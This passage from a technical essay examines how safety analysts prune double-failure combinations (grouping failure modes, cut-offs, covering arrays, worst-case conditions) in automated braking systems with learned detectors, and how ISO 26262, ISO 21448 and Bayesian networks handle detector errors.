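| Front only | The other three wheels are unaffected, and other systems offset some of the pull | Not critical |
| Rear, then front | Less stable at first, but one rear wheel still grips | Limited |
| Front, then rear | May veer into oncoming traffic where cars drive on the right | Relatively critical |
| Both at once | Sudden braking and a strong turning force surprise the driver | Very critical |

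A single bus failure can cause the worst case by locking both left wheels at once, so the team rated it as very critical. That rating is doubtful, because the same failure also locks the two right wheels. The car would brake on both sides, and the strong turning force might not arise. The team analysed only the left pair to keep the example small, but a real analysis would need a separate effect for all four wheels locking.

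### When there are still too many cut sets

Backward search can still produce a very long list because an AND gate multiplies the numbers of causes of its inputs. If each of the 41 camera faults and 26 radar faults in the longest published list could make its sensor miss a pedestrian, they would form 1,066 two-fault cut sets. Adding a lidar with 27 such faults would replace these with 28,782 three-fault cut sets.

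Analysts shorten such lists with a cut-off. They drop cut sets that contain more than a chosen number of failures, or whose probability falls below a chosen value. Choi and Cho, in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, tried several probability cut-offs on a fault tree with 677 basic events:

| Cut-off | Cut sets kept | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|---|
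| 10⁻⁸ | 230 | 0.00024164 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,245 | 0.00024407 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12,201 | 0.00024420 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 103,170 | 0.00024420 |

The first 230 of roughly 100,000 cut sets account for about 99 per cent of the probability, but cutting the list short distorts the importance of some individual events. Based on the shortest list, the top event would become 8.5 times as likely if one event with a probability of 0.00034 were certain to happen. After correcting for the missing cut sets, Choi and Cho put the figure at 11.1.

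A probability cut-off can remove dangerous combinations involving learned components, because an error that is rare on average can be almost certain in some conditions. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and the probability that the radar chip is dead at any given moment is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of both failures together is 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ removes the pair. If low sun makes the camera miss half of all pedestrians, the probability rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 25 times the cut-off. The analyst would need to apply the cut-off separately for each operating condition.

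A plain probability cut-off also doesn't show how much it has left out. Modarres and Dezfuli (1984), in *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees*, combined limits on size and probability so that analysts could calculate the largest possible error. Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues (1992) made the same calculation possible with a limit on size alone.

A limit on combination size suits hardware better than learned components. If N failures are independent and none has a probability above q, the chance that three or more occur together is at most the number of triples times q³. For 1,000 hardware failures with a probability of one in a million each, this bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an analyst can stop at pairs and miss very little. For the 48 detector errors, with a probability of one in 100 each, it is 0.017, or about one encounter in 60. Most of those encounters would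 probably end safely, but the bound is too high to justify ignoring triples.

Newer programs make the search faster. *Fast-MCS* (2026) starts from the paths that keep a system working, such as camera–fusion–actuator and radar–fusion–actuator. It then finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of components whose failure blocks every path, by repeatedly dividing the paths into those that contain a given component and those that do not. *Fault Tree Analysis* (2020) may be more helpful to readers because it picks out the most probable minimal cut set. It uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds the best solution satisfying a set of logical conditions.

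### Combinations that the model cannot express

Neither strategy can find a combination that its model cannot describe. In the brake-by-wire example, both control units must agree before the brakes apply. The rule for each unit covers only sensor faults that the unit passes on, not failures inside the unit. The cut sets therefore cannot include two broken control units that both order full braking, although this combination would lock the wheels.

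The pair of late fusion and weak brakes is a harder case. HiP-HOPS has categories for late outputs and wrong values, so an engineer can write a rule that the car hits the pedestrian if the order is late AND the braking force is low. But to write that rule, the engineer must already have found the dangerous pair. If the rules record only that the car still stops in time after each failure alone, the software has no basis for combining them.

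AutoSteve would miss the pair too, because current reaches the brakes in both cases. Price gives a similar example of a wire that carries some current, but too little to operate a relay. *A layered approach to automated electrical safety analysis in automotive environments* (Price, Snooke and Lewis, 2006) reduces this problem by separating the description of a circuit's functions from the electrical calculation. Engineers can start with a rough calculation and replace it with a numerical one when they know the exact component values. A numerical simulation of the braking system could find the late-and-weak pair even if no one suspected it beforehand, as long as the simulation included a pedestrian at a suitable distance.

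Fault trees built only from AND and OR gates also assume that an extra failure never makes things better. The ghost car breaks this assumption, because it makes the system brake when it has missed a real pedestrian. HiP-HOPS supports NOT gates, which can express such cases, but an engineer again has to think of the case first.

### Learned components have no short rule

For conventional software, a program can sometimes work out the failure rules by itself. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) derived them from the code of an industrial safety system and passed them to HiP-HOPS. The combined results matched those of a reference model in another tool. This method would not produce a useful rule for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on very many trained values rather than a few readable conditions.

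*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that a rule for a missed object would have to contain the combination of scene conditions that triggers the miss, which is the object itself plus, for example, bad weather or an unusual appearance. An engineer could write "pedestrian AND rain AND dark coat", but nobody can list every such combination in advance.

One way around this is to treat the learned component as a single basic event. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does so in its fault tree, where the event stands for insufficient performance rather than a random hardware failure. The event gets a probability budget, which gives the developers a clear target. However, the analysis assumes that the camera works normally and the image data arrive uncorrupted, so the tree cannot show how a dirty lens and a weak detector might combine.

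*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) replaces fixed rules with probabilities. It studies designs in which a verified safety layer may use selected outputs from a machine-learning layer, which creates new paths for errors to spread. Its model gives each link between two functions a probability that an error in the first causes an error in the second. If all the probabilities are 1, the model becomes an ordinary fault tree. Probabilities seem to suit a detector better than fixed rules, since a blurred image might make it miss 30 per cent of pedestrians rather than all or none. The method assumes that information flows only from sensing to control. A moving car does not quite fit that assumption, because braking changes what the camera records next.

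The probabilities still have to be estimated. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) estimates how errors spread by injecting them into the AI modules of a simulated vehicle. Its model, which accounts for this spread, predicted reliability more accurately than the benchmark models did. The paper leaves measuring the uncertainty of its estimates to future work, so using them to rule out rare pairs would be risky.

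Other recent work improves forward search. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injects camera and lidar faults into a complete driving system and uses fuzzing, an automated search that keeps varying the test inputs, to look for safety violations. It also checks that the faults caused each violation, because some violations occur without any fault. To show that the danger comes from the combination of two faults, a tester would need four sets of runs: without faults, with each fault alone, and with both. At 50 runs per set, testing one pair in one setting would take 200 simulations.

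Preparing the tests also takes time. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write them, which cuts the estimated preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. If a pair took as long as a single fault type, preparing tests for the braking system's 1,200 pairs would take 200 hours instead of 14,400. The tests flip one, three or five bits in the perception, planning or control software. Faults in control did the most damage and faults in perception generally did the least. Pruning perception faults could still miss dangerous pairs, because the failure of either of the braking system's two detectors looks harmless unless the other fails too.

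Similar methods can identify the causes of a failure after it happens. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how to do this with minimal cut sets. That requires a fault tree, which a system of several AI models may not have. *SETA* (2026) works without one. It repeatedly alters the inputs, records how far each module's output deviates, and assigns each module a share of the blame for the failure.

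Those shares can be the same for a dangerous pair of failures as for two failures that are each dangerous alone. If 100 accidents each required both the camera and radar detectors to fail, each detector would get a share of one half. The shares would be the same if the camera alone caused 50 accidents and the radar alone caused the other 50. An engineer could tell the cases apart by checking which modules deviated in the same run.

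## Which shortcuts do analysts take, and what does each lose?

A pruning rule leaves combinations out of an analysis before anyone examines their effects. Software has reduced the need for such rules, but *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2014) notes that even a program usually has to select which combinations to try. Besides probability cut-offs and the limit of two faults, analysts can choose from at least six rules. Some appear in published analyses, some are recommended, and others are shortcuts an analyst might be tempted to take.

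### Grouping failure modes with the same effect

An analyst could group each braking detector's 24 failure modes into three: a missed obstacle, a report of an obstacle that isn't there, and a flawed report of a real obstacle (wrong class, position or confidence, or late). This cuts the number of cross-component pairs from 1,200 to 129.

Schmid and colleagues similarly treated corrupted messages, failed processors and lost power all as "no transmission" in BMW's automated driving system. They could do this because the system protects its messages against corruption, so a receiver treats a damaged message like a missing one. That protection doesn't catch a detector's mistakes, because a message that wrongly places a pedestrian on the pavement still arrives undamaged.

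Failure modes that have the same effect alone can have different effects in a pair. If the camera mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist, or reports the pedestrian 0.6 seconds late, the car still stops normally because the radar reports on time. Both errors therefore go into the "flawed report" group. If the radar also misses the pedestrian, the car still brakes on time after the misclassification, but after the late report it travels 6 metres further, exceeding its 4.75-metre margin, and hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. An analyst who considers only the misclassification when filling in the cell for "flawed report" and a radar miss will overlook the collision.

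The analyst can fix this with little extra work by checking, before merging two failure modes, whether they would still have the same effect if the backup had failed. A very late report would then move to the "no report" group, leaving the total at three groups.

### Keeping only severe single failures

If a worksheet has 60 failure modes and 15 of them are rated catastrophic or critical, pairing only those 15 leaves 105 pairs instead of 1,770. The severity ratings already exist, and it seems natural to start with the worst failures. Brezhnev's ranking of component groups by their single failures follows similar logic.

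Keeping only the failures that are severe on their own is probably the worst of the six rules, because it keeps the least informative pairs. A burnt-out brake actuator is catastrophic whatever else fails, so pairing it with other failures adds almost nothing to the ordinary FMEA. The rule also drops failures that look harmless only because something else compensates for them. None of the five failure modes in the braking matrix is worse than marginal alone, so keeping only catastrophic and critical failures would delete all ten pairs, including the two that cause a collision.

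To fix this, the analyst can rate each failure again, assuming that its backup has already failed, much as the 1980 military standard requires for undetectable failures. The camera's failure to detect a pedestrian is then rated catastrophic and stays in the analysis. Failures that are catastrophic on their own need a design change rather than analysis in more pairs.

### Keeping only a function and its monitor

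Analysts can reasonably start with pairs in which one failure disables a function and the other disables its safety mechanism, because ISO 26262's definition of a dual-point failure centres on them. In the braking system, the monitor has four failure modes and watches two detectors with 24 each, so keeping only these pairs leaves 192 of the 1,200.

It loses late fusion with weak brakes, and the ISO definition is no excuse, because it makes these pairs only a minimum.

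It also helps to list the reserves the design depends on, such as stopping distance, time or battery charge, and to keep every pair of failures that use up the same one. In the braking system, late fusion and weak brakes both use up the 4.75-metre reserve, as would late reports from both detectors.

### Keeping only pairs that share a path, a place or a time

Two failures can interact only if something connects them, so an analyst may keep only pairs on the same signal path, in the same part of the car or within the same few seconds. Engineers who use AutoSteve on one circuit at a time limit the pairs in a similar way. This is often right, because a broken workshop data port, for example, has no signal path to the brakes.

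In the braking system, signals run from each detector to the fusion unit and on to the actuator, with a branch to the monitor. If the analyst keeps only pairs of failures in components linked by a signal path, either directly or through a third component, 592 of the 1,200 pairs remain. Of the 608 dropped, 576 pair a camera failure with a radar failure. The two detectors don't exchange signals, but both send signals to the fusion unit, which needs at least one of them. A rule that keeps only pairs of components located close together could drop the same 576 pairs, because the camera is behind the windscreen and the radar is in the bumper, even though both may share a fuse.

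A time window can miss a double failure when a component's output depends on earlier inputs. Suppose the fusion unit accepts an obstacle only after the same detector has reported it for half a second. The radar loses a pedestrian for a moment and recovers, and 0.2 seconds later the camera loses the pedestrian. The two errors never overlap, but neither detector now has a report that has lasted half a second, so the fusion unit stops braking.

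BMW's analysis did not take this shortcut. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020), a companion paper on the same project, treats successive failures the same way as overlapping ones. In Schmid and colleagues' model, a failure never disappears once it has begun. This is a sensible, cautious assumption for a broken control unit, but for a detector it would mean that the camera stayed blind permanently after missing one pedestrian.

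A tool's limits can also exclude combinations that analysts never decided to leave out. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) describes a safety analysis of an electric bicycle that used a simulation program. The program could activate faults on several signals at once, but not two faults on the same signal. Engineers could work around this limit by putting one fault at each end of the connection or by writing a new fault that imitated both. In some cases they also had to apply the same fault to several signals, which meant changing the model. A team that skipped this extra work would leave those combinations unexamined.

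The analyst can repair the path rule by following signals forward and keeping every pair whose paths join. This restores the 576 camera–radar pairs but leaves 1,168 of the 1,200 pairs to analyze, so in a system this small the repaired rule removes only 32.

### Analysing only the worst operating condition

Using one setting instead of 243 cuts the matrix from 291,600 cells to 1,200. Analysts argue that a car that copes at high speed, in the dark, on a wet downhill road will cope in any other setting.

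But the worst condition can hide what a pair of failures adds. The braking system needs 9.25 metres to stop from 36 km/h even without a fault. If the analyst takes a pedestrian 9 metres ahead as the worst case, every cell reads "collision", as would a cell with no failures. Even at 12 metres, combining late fusion with weak brakes seems to add nothing to the effects of each failure alone.

Different pairs also have different worst conditions. Low sun impairs the camera but not the radar. For a ghost obstacle, which makes the car brake unnecessarily, the worst case is an empty road ahead and a lorry close behind.

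Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured what worst-case testing leaves behind in vision-language models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions and damaged both the image and the wording. There were five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This makes 400 combinations per question. They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly without damage and with each kind of damage alone:

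| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed every single-damage test | 540 | 658 |
| Share of these that failed under at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Share still failing somewhere after passing all 25 maximum-strength combinations | 14.1% | 11.4% |

These are not failures of driving systems. Part of the gap arises because the researchers generated each strength level separately, so a stronger typing error may fall on a different letter, and a stronger brightness change may darken the image instead of lightening it. Real conditions often vary in this way too, since heavier rain changes more about a scene than the number of drops.

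It is better to test each pair under its own condition, chosen so that the system only just tolerates either failure alone. With late fusion alone, the vehicle avoids a collision only if the pedestrian is at least 13.25 metres away. With weak brakes alone the minimum is 13 metres, and with both failures it is 17. One test of the pair at 15 metres would find the collision.

### Covering the conditions in pairs

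Instead of picking one setting, the analyst can pick a few that cover every pair of conditions. A pairwise covering array is a list of settings in which each value of each condition appears at least once with each value of every other condition. In an example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, four factors with two values each make 16 settings, but five are enough. Here is the same array with driving conditions:

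| Setting | Light | Road | Speed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Slow | Flat |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Fast | Downhill |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Fast | Downhill |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Slow | Downhill |
| 5 | Night | Wet | Fast | Flat |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The light and road columns, for example, have day–dry in row 1, day–wet in row 2, night–dry in row 3 and night–wet in rows 4 and 5. The table covers all 24 pairs of values, but the full combination of night, wet, fast and downhill never appears.

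*Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes how a program builds such a list. The program starts with every combination of the first two conditions, then adds the other conditions one at a time. For each one, it chooses values that cover as many new pairs as possible and adds rows for any pairs still missing.

The smallest possible pairwise array for the braking system's five conditions at three levels each has 11 rows, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019). The reduction grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions at three levels make 59,049 settings, but 14 rows cover all their pairs.

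Getting the smallest array may take some effort, because the ready-made ones in NIST's library, which date from 2008, are often considerably larger than the smallest known ones, as Grömping found in *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing*. Grömping took up the subject after a quality manager asked how to cover the combinations of factors in a large vehicle system. This suggests some demand from industry, but doesn't show that car makers routinely use these arrays in an FMEA.

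A pairwise array can miss effects that need three conditions. Suppose late fusion and weak brakes cause a collision only at medium speed, at medium distance and on a downhill road. Three conditions at three levels have 27 combinations, and an 11-row array contains at most 11 of them, so it will probably miss the collision. Covering all triples takes at least 27 rows.

An analyst who deletes a row because it contains an impossible pair, such as dry tarmac in heavy rain, may also lose the other nine pairs of values in that row. An array covers only the levels it was given, so one with distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres misses the collision between 13 and 17 metres, however many rows it has. The analyst should therefore choose levels near the known margins first, tell the array-building program which pairs are impossible, and then add by hand any setting that already looks dangerous.

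### How many factors does a software failure need?

The case for covering arrays rests on studies that NIST ran from 1999 to 2004 to find how many conditions had to be true at once for software to fail. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that required two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing every altitude and every flow rate separately could miss this failure, but testing every pair of values would catch it.

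NIST lists data from 15 years of medical device recalls, a web browser, a server, a NASA database and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers planted the TCAS errors, while the others occurred naturally. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures involved three or more, and nearly all involved no more than six. NIST calls this the interaction rule.

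The rule gives only limited support for small arrays. Estimates of the share of software faults that pairwise testing would find range from 50 to 97 per cent, and NIST says that testing pairs is not enough. It recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, which in several studies found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. For the braking system's five conditions, covering every group of four takes at least 81 of the 243 settings, and covering every group of five takes all 243. Following NIST's advice would therefore cut the number of settings by at most two thirds, compared with 95 per cent for the pairwise array.

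In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also set the condition that the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events. A driving system may not meet this condition if it tracks objects from frame to frame and the effects of its failures can depend on their order.

### Does the pattern hold for learned components?

The condition for the altitude failure fits on one line of code, as two comparisons joined by AND. A neural network has no such line, so the interaction rule needs separate evidence for networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several attempts to apply combinatorial testing to networks, by covering combinations of active neurons, of labels in the same image, or of features that a model has learned. These methods define a "factor" differently, so full coverage would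 mean something different for each.

The best support for a low-order pattern comes from *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026). The researchers tested five models, including an object detector for driving scenes and a traffic-sign classifier, on inputs with up to four kinds of change, such as blur or brightness. If the changes acted independently, accuracies would multiply, so 90 per cent under one change and 80 per cent under another would give 72 per cent under both. Measured accuracy often differs from this product, so they trained another model on the results of all tests with one or two changes and used it to predict the results with three or four.

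Three changes at six levels each (counting "none") give 216 tests, of which 91 involve at most two changes and 125 involve all three. More than 90 per cent of the predicted accuracies were within 10 percentage points of the true ones. In the region where all three changes were strong, for which the second model had no data, the largest error was 10.9 points. Average accuracy under many changes therefore seems fairly predictable from tests with few changes.

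Individual failures look much less predictable. Wan and Wang also tried pairwise arrays, with four factors: the kind and strength of the image damage, and the kind and strength of the text damage. If every failure depended on just two of these, any pairwise array would expose every vulnerable question. Here is what 25 tests per question found:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
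|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that had broken other models | 80% | 80% |

So more than 40 per cent of the vulnerable questions had failures that depended on three or four factors. Despite its gaps, testing the strongest damage first did better than even the best of the 64 arrays. These results are compatible with those of Arif and colleagues because under 0.6 per cent of the individual answers given under combined damage were wrong. Failures that rare barely change an average, even though they affected more than a quarter of the questions.

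For a double-failure matrix, the individual failures matter more, because the combination in a single dangerous cell is enough to cause an accident. The last row of the table is probably the most useful result for engineers who retrain a detector every few months. The settings that broke the previous version are a good starting point for testing the next one, and adding them to an array takes little work.

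An array also cannot supply error rates, so an analyst can use it to find effects but not to estimate how often they will happen. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes testing an object detector on images selected to cover combinations of two, three or four features. The pass rates did not match the developer's quality figures. A mismatch is to be expected, because an array includes rare combinations about as often as common ones.

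### Three rules in sequence

Each rule can look reasonable by itself, and the savings multiply when an analyst applies several. Suppose the braking team groups the detector failure modes, replaces the 243 settings with the 11-row array, and then keeps only pairs that include the monitor:

| Step | Pairs | Settings | Cells | Hours at five minutes a cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 1,200 | 243 | 291,600 | 24,300 |
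| Group each detector's 24 failure modes into 3 | 129 | 243 | 31,347 | 2,612 |
| Use the 11-row pairwise array | 129 | 11 | 1,419 | 118 |
| Keep only pairs with the monitor | 56 | 11 | 616 | 51 |

These steps reduce fourteen years of work to less than a fortnight. But the last step keeps only pairs that include the monitor, so it removes the most dangerous cell in the matrix, where the camera and radar detectors both miss. Examining that pair in all 11 settings would have taken 55 minutes.

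Analysts have good precedents for dropping multiple failures. *STEAM & MoSAFE* removes a branch with multiple failures from its own driving example and notes that this is standard in fault tree analysis. However, it treats redundant sensors differently, because an analyst may want to define a joint error pattern for several inputs, such as a camera and a lidar that miss the same object at the same time.

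A defender of the monitor rule could argue that the team misapplied it. ISO's definition of a safety mechanism includes controlling the effects of a failure, and the radar does this by triggering braking when the camera misses a pedestrian. If the team classifies the radar as the camera's safety mechanism, the rule also keeps the nine camera–radar pairs. The matrix then grows to 65 pairs and 715 cells, or about 60 hours of work.

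This reply is correct but limited, because it makes the result depend on a label. The analysis includes two sensors that could miss the same pedestrian if one is labeled a mechanism in the safety concept, but not if they are labeled equal inputs, even though the chance of a miss is the same. Designers of sensor fusion may prefer to call them equal inputs. Relabeling a sensor would also still leave out the combination of late fusion and weak brakes.

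The simpler solution is to skip the third rule, which restricts the pairs to the monitor. Grouping and the covering array had already cut the work to 118 hours, about three weeks for one person. The third rule saves another 67 hours but removes both pairs that cause a collision in the original matrix.

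## Can a learned component's errors be treated as latent faults?

Like a latent fault, the camera detector's failure to detect a pedestrian goes unnoticed and does no harm while the radar works. Such errors belong in the double-failure matrix, but they usually don't fit the hardware metrics in ISO 26262. The standard's latent-fault calculations need a failure rate per hour, a moment when the fault begins and an interval in which something could detect it, and a detector's mistakes usually have none of these.

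### A stuck relay and a blind spot

The relay that cuts the power in Das and Taylor's steering system could stick closed. We can compare this failure with the errors of a camera detector that always misses people in wheelchairs because its training images contained almost none.

| | Stuck relay | Detector that misses wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| When the problem begins | At a random moment, after some hours of use | Before the first car leaves the factory |
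| Cars affected | One | Every car with the same version |
| When it matters | Whenever the motor needs to lose power | Only when a wheelchair user is in view |
| What a self-test at start-up finds | The relay does not switch | Nothing, unless the test includes such an image |
| What ends it | A new relay | A change of scene, or permanently a new version |

The formula for double failures does not work for the first row, because it assumes only a small chance that the relay has already failed. The learned component's blind spot is in the car from the first day, so the chance that it is already present is 1, and a failure rate per hour cannot describe it.

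The class of other faults also depends on the scene. A dead radar chip is harmless when most pedestrians step out, because the camera still triggers braking, but it is enough to cause an accident by itself when the camera misses a wheelchair user. But ISO 26262 gives each fault only one class per safety goal. Classifying faults by their worst scene makes almost any fault in a pair of learned detectors single-point, while classifying them by the usual scene leaves the camera's blind spot out of the analysis.

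Some faults in learned components do fit the standard. A flipped bit in the memory that stores the network's trained values is an ordinary latent hardware fault. It occurs at random, at some rate, and stays until the computer reloads the values. It can easily stay hidden because it may make the detector only slightly worse. A check of the stored values at every start would find it.

### Leaving learned errors to other standards

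One response is to keep such errors out of the multiple-point analysis and handle them under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Here the blind spot is a "functional insufficiency", the standard's term for such a weakness, and a wheelchair user crossing the road is the "triggering condition" that exposes it.

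ISO 21448 classes an insufficiency as multiple-point if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements, when one or more triggering conditions activate them. Suppose the radar detector tends to lose pedestrians in front of a metal guard rail, and another detector tends to miss wheelchair users. If a wheelchair user crosses in front of a guard rail, both detectors can fail and the car does not brake. The analyst therefore looks for scenes that trigger two insufficiencies at once, and how long the first one has stayed hidden hardly matters. The standard has no equivalent of the 90 per cent latent-fault target. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them.

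ISO/PAS 8800 links ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI. A draft from August 2024 (ISO, 2024) addresses malfunctions of an AI system by adapting clauses from Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which cover systems, software and supporting processes, and addresses functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. The draft does not list Part 5 of ISO 26262, which contains the latent-fault metric and the plausibility test, among the parts it adapts.

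The draft proposes a causal model for tracing insufficiencies to their sources and deriving safety requirements from them. It also sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, a structured case that the AI elements are safe enough. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. It therefore seems that a manufacturer would have to justify its own choice of which combinations to analyse, with no default such as stopping at pairs.

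Dividing the work between standards suits pairs in which both failures are of the same kind, but many pairs are mixed. Of the braking system's 1,200 cross-component pairs, 576, almost half, combine a detector error with a conventional failure, such as a late camera report with weak brakes. ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, and ISO 21448 leaves broken parts to ISO 26262, so two teams could each assume that the other had covered the mixed pairs. It makes sense to keep learned errors out of the hardware metrics, but someone still has to examine these pairs.

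### Entering misses in a fault tree

Another option is to give the detector's errors a probability and put them in the fault tree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for an aircraft emergency braking system, concentrating on its alert to pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The detector is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. The randomness comes from the surroundings, because nobody knows in advance which images the camera will record:

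**failure probability = the summed probability of all images that the detector gets wrong**

This number depends on both the detector and its surroundings. If airports changed the design of their signs, the number could rise sharply without any change to the detector. The paper acknowledges that such drift is a concern and applies the probability only to a period in which the mix of inputs stays stable.

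The system collects 12 images during the approach and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more, in any order. The safety assessment allows one failure in 5,000 approaches. The paper treats each image as an independent trial and finds that a miss rate of about 12.4 per cent per image would just meet this limit. It sets the requirement at 10 per cent, which would result in about one failure in 20,000 approaches.

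This result depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are independent. In a simpler case, suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of images and an accident requires five misses out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance of an accident is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five images share the cause of the error, such as a dirty sign, the detector misses all of them or none, and the chance is one in ten.

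In the aircraft system, complete sharing would make failures 500 times as frequent as the budget allows, but even very little sharing is enough to exceed the budget. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the detector misses it in every image, while misses of the other signs remain independent. The average miss rate can still be 10 per cent, but the system now fails about once in 950 approaches, five times the allowed rate.

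The paper acknowledges that consecutive images from a video are not independent. It argues that the model is used only to set requirements, and that engineers must then verify the detector on realistic, correlated data. This works for the requirement on the whole system, which engineers can test directly. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in 5,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

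The limit of 10 per cent per image is a poor substitute for that test, because a detector can meet it and still fail far too often. Checking even this limit takes at least 26,393 independent images, by the paper's estimate. About 2,200 approaches would supply that many at 12 images each, but the images from one approach are near-copies of the same scene, so they provide much less evidence than images of separate scenes.

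Car makers would face another problem if they added such probabilities to PMHF, the standard's hourly failure rate for hardware. Suppose each braking detector independently misses one pedestrian in 100, and the system has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. Both detectors then miss the same pedestrian at a rate of 100 FIT, ten times the ASIL D target. The design would exceed the target even if its hardware never failed, and the total would be a poor measure of the hardware. A separate budget per encounter, similar to the aircraft system's, avoids this while keeping both kinds of failure in the same tree.

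### Making the probabilities conditional

In a Bayesian network, the probability of an error can depend on the circumstances. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of probabilities with one row for each combination of values of the variables that point to it.

In the braking system, an arrow could run from "low sun" to "camera misses". Suppose the sun is low in one encounter in 100, and the camera misses half of all pedestrians in those encounters and one in 200 in the others. The average miss rate is still about one in 100, but half of the misses occur in the 1 per cent of encounters with low sun.

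Knowing that the camera misses more often in low sun does not change the long-run total for a camera miss combined with a dead radar chip, because low sun does not break chips. (It would change the total for two detectors that both miss more often in low sun.) It does show when the pair is most dangerous, so engineers could make a car with a dead radar chip slow down in low sun. An average probability in a fault tree gives them no basis for such a rule.

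Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built such a network for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human driver. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and a monitor based on a method called SafeML checks for distribution shift, meaning that the images on the road differ from the training images. The monitor compares the colours of each image with those of training images of the sign that the neural network reported, and raises a flag if the difference is statistically significant.

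The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. It then gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

| Monitor's flag | Speed compared with the reported limit | Most probable state | Probability of "critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not raised | Within it | Fully safe (42%) | 4% |
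| Not raised | Above it | Elevated risk (32%) | 4% |
| Raised | Within it | Critical ML failure | 54% |
| Raised | Above it | Critical ML failure | 42% |

The flag alone outweighed normal readings for speed and distance, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious driving mode. This approach suits a learned component's errors much better than a failure rate does, because the network estimates whether the sign reading is unreliable now, regardless of when the underlying weakness began.

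The result depends on whether the monitor's flag is correct. When the monitor wrongly flagged a correctly read sign, the probability of "critical ML failure" was 54 per cent, the same as for a misread sign. Without the monitor, a vehicle that was breaking the real speed limit could still count as "fully safe" because it had misread the sign. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also report that the monitor occasionally missed errors. Most of their ten published cases involve signs that the neural network had misread, so the cases can't show how often the monitor misses an error or raises a false alarm.

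The number of combinations also grows quickly in Bayesian networks. If every detector error has arrows from all five operating conditions, each error's table needs 243 rows, and the 48 tables together need the 11,664 rates counted earlier. Analysts can shorten the tables by leaving out arrows, but each time they do, they assume that one variable does not directly influence another. That assumption can hide a dangerous combination, just as a pruning rule can.

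### When a safety layer relies on a learned output

A learned component's error can also stop a safety mechanism from working when the mechanism itself has no fault. *Synergistic Simplex* analyses a car with a neural driving system and a separate safety layer, which uses a conventional lidar detector that engineers can verify. The safety layer brakes if the neural system misses an obstacle. An earlier version of the design also braked for harmless obstacles in neighbouring lanes, so the new version lets the safety layer use the neural system's estimate of where the lanes are.

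If that estimate is wrong, the safety layer may place an obstacle in the next lane when it is straight ahead. This need not affect braking as long as the neural system detects the obstacle itself. The error therefore resembles a latent fault in a safety mechanism, except that it may disappear at the next bend.

The paper's fault analysis uses three probabilities:

- *f₁*, that a lane error alone makes the car behave unsafely
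- *f₂*, that a missed obstacle does so if no safety layer steps in
- *f₃*, that a lane error corrupts the safety layer

The last column uses invented values of 10, 90 and 50 per cent.

| Design | Obstacle missed, lanes correct | Obstacle missed, lanes wrong | Example with lanes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural system alone | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
| Safety layer without lane estimates | 0 | f₁ | 10% |
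| Safety layer with lane estimates | 0 | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 50.5% |

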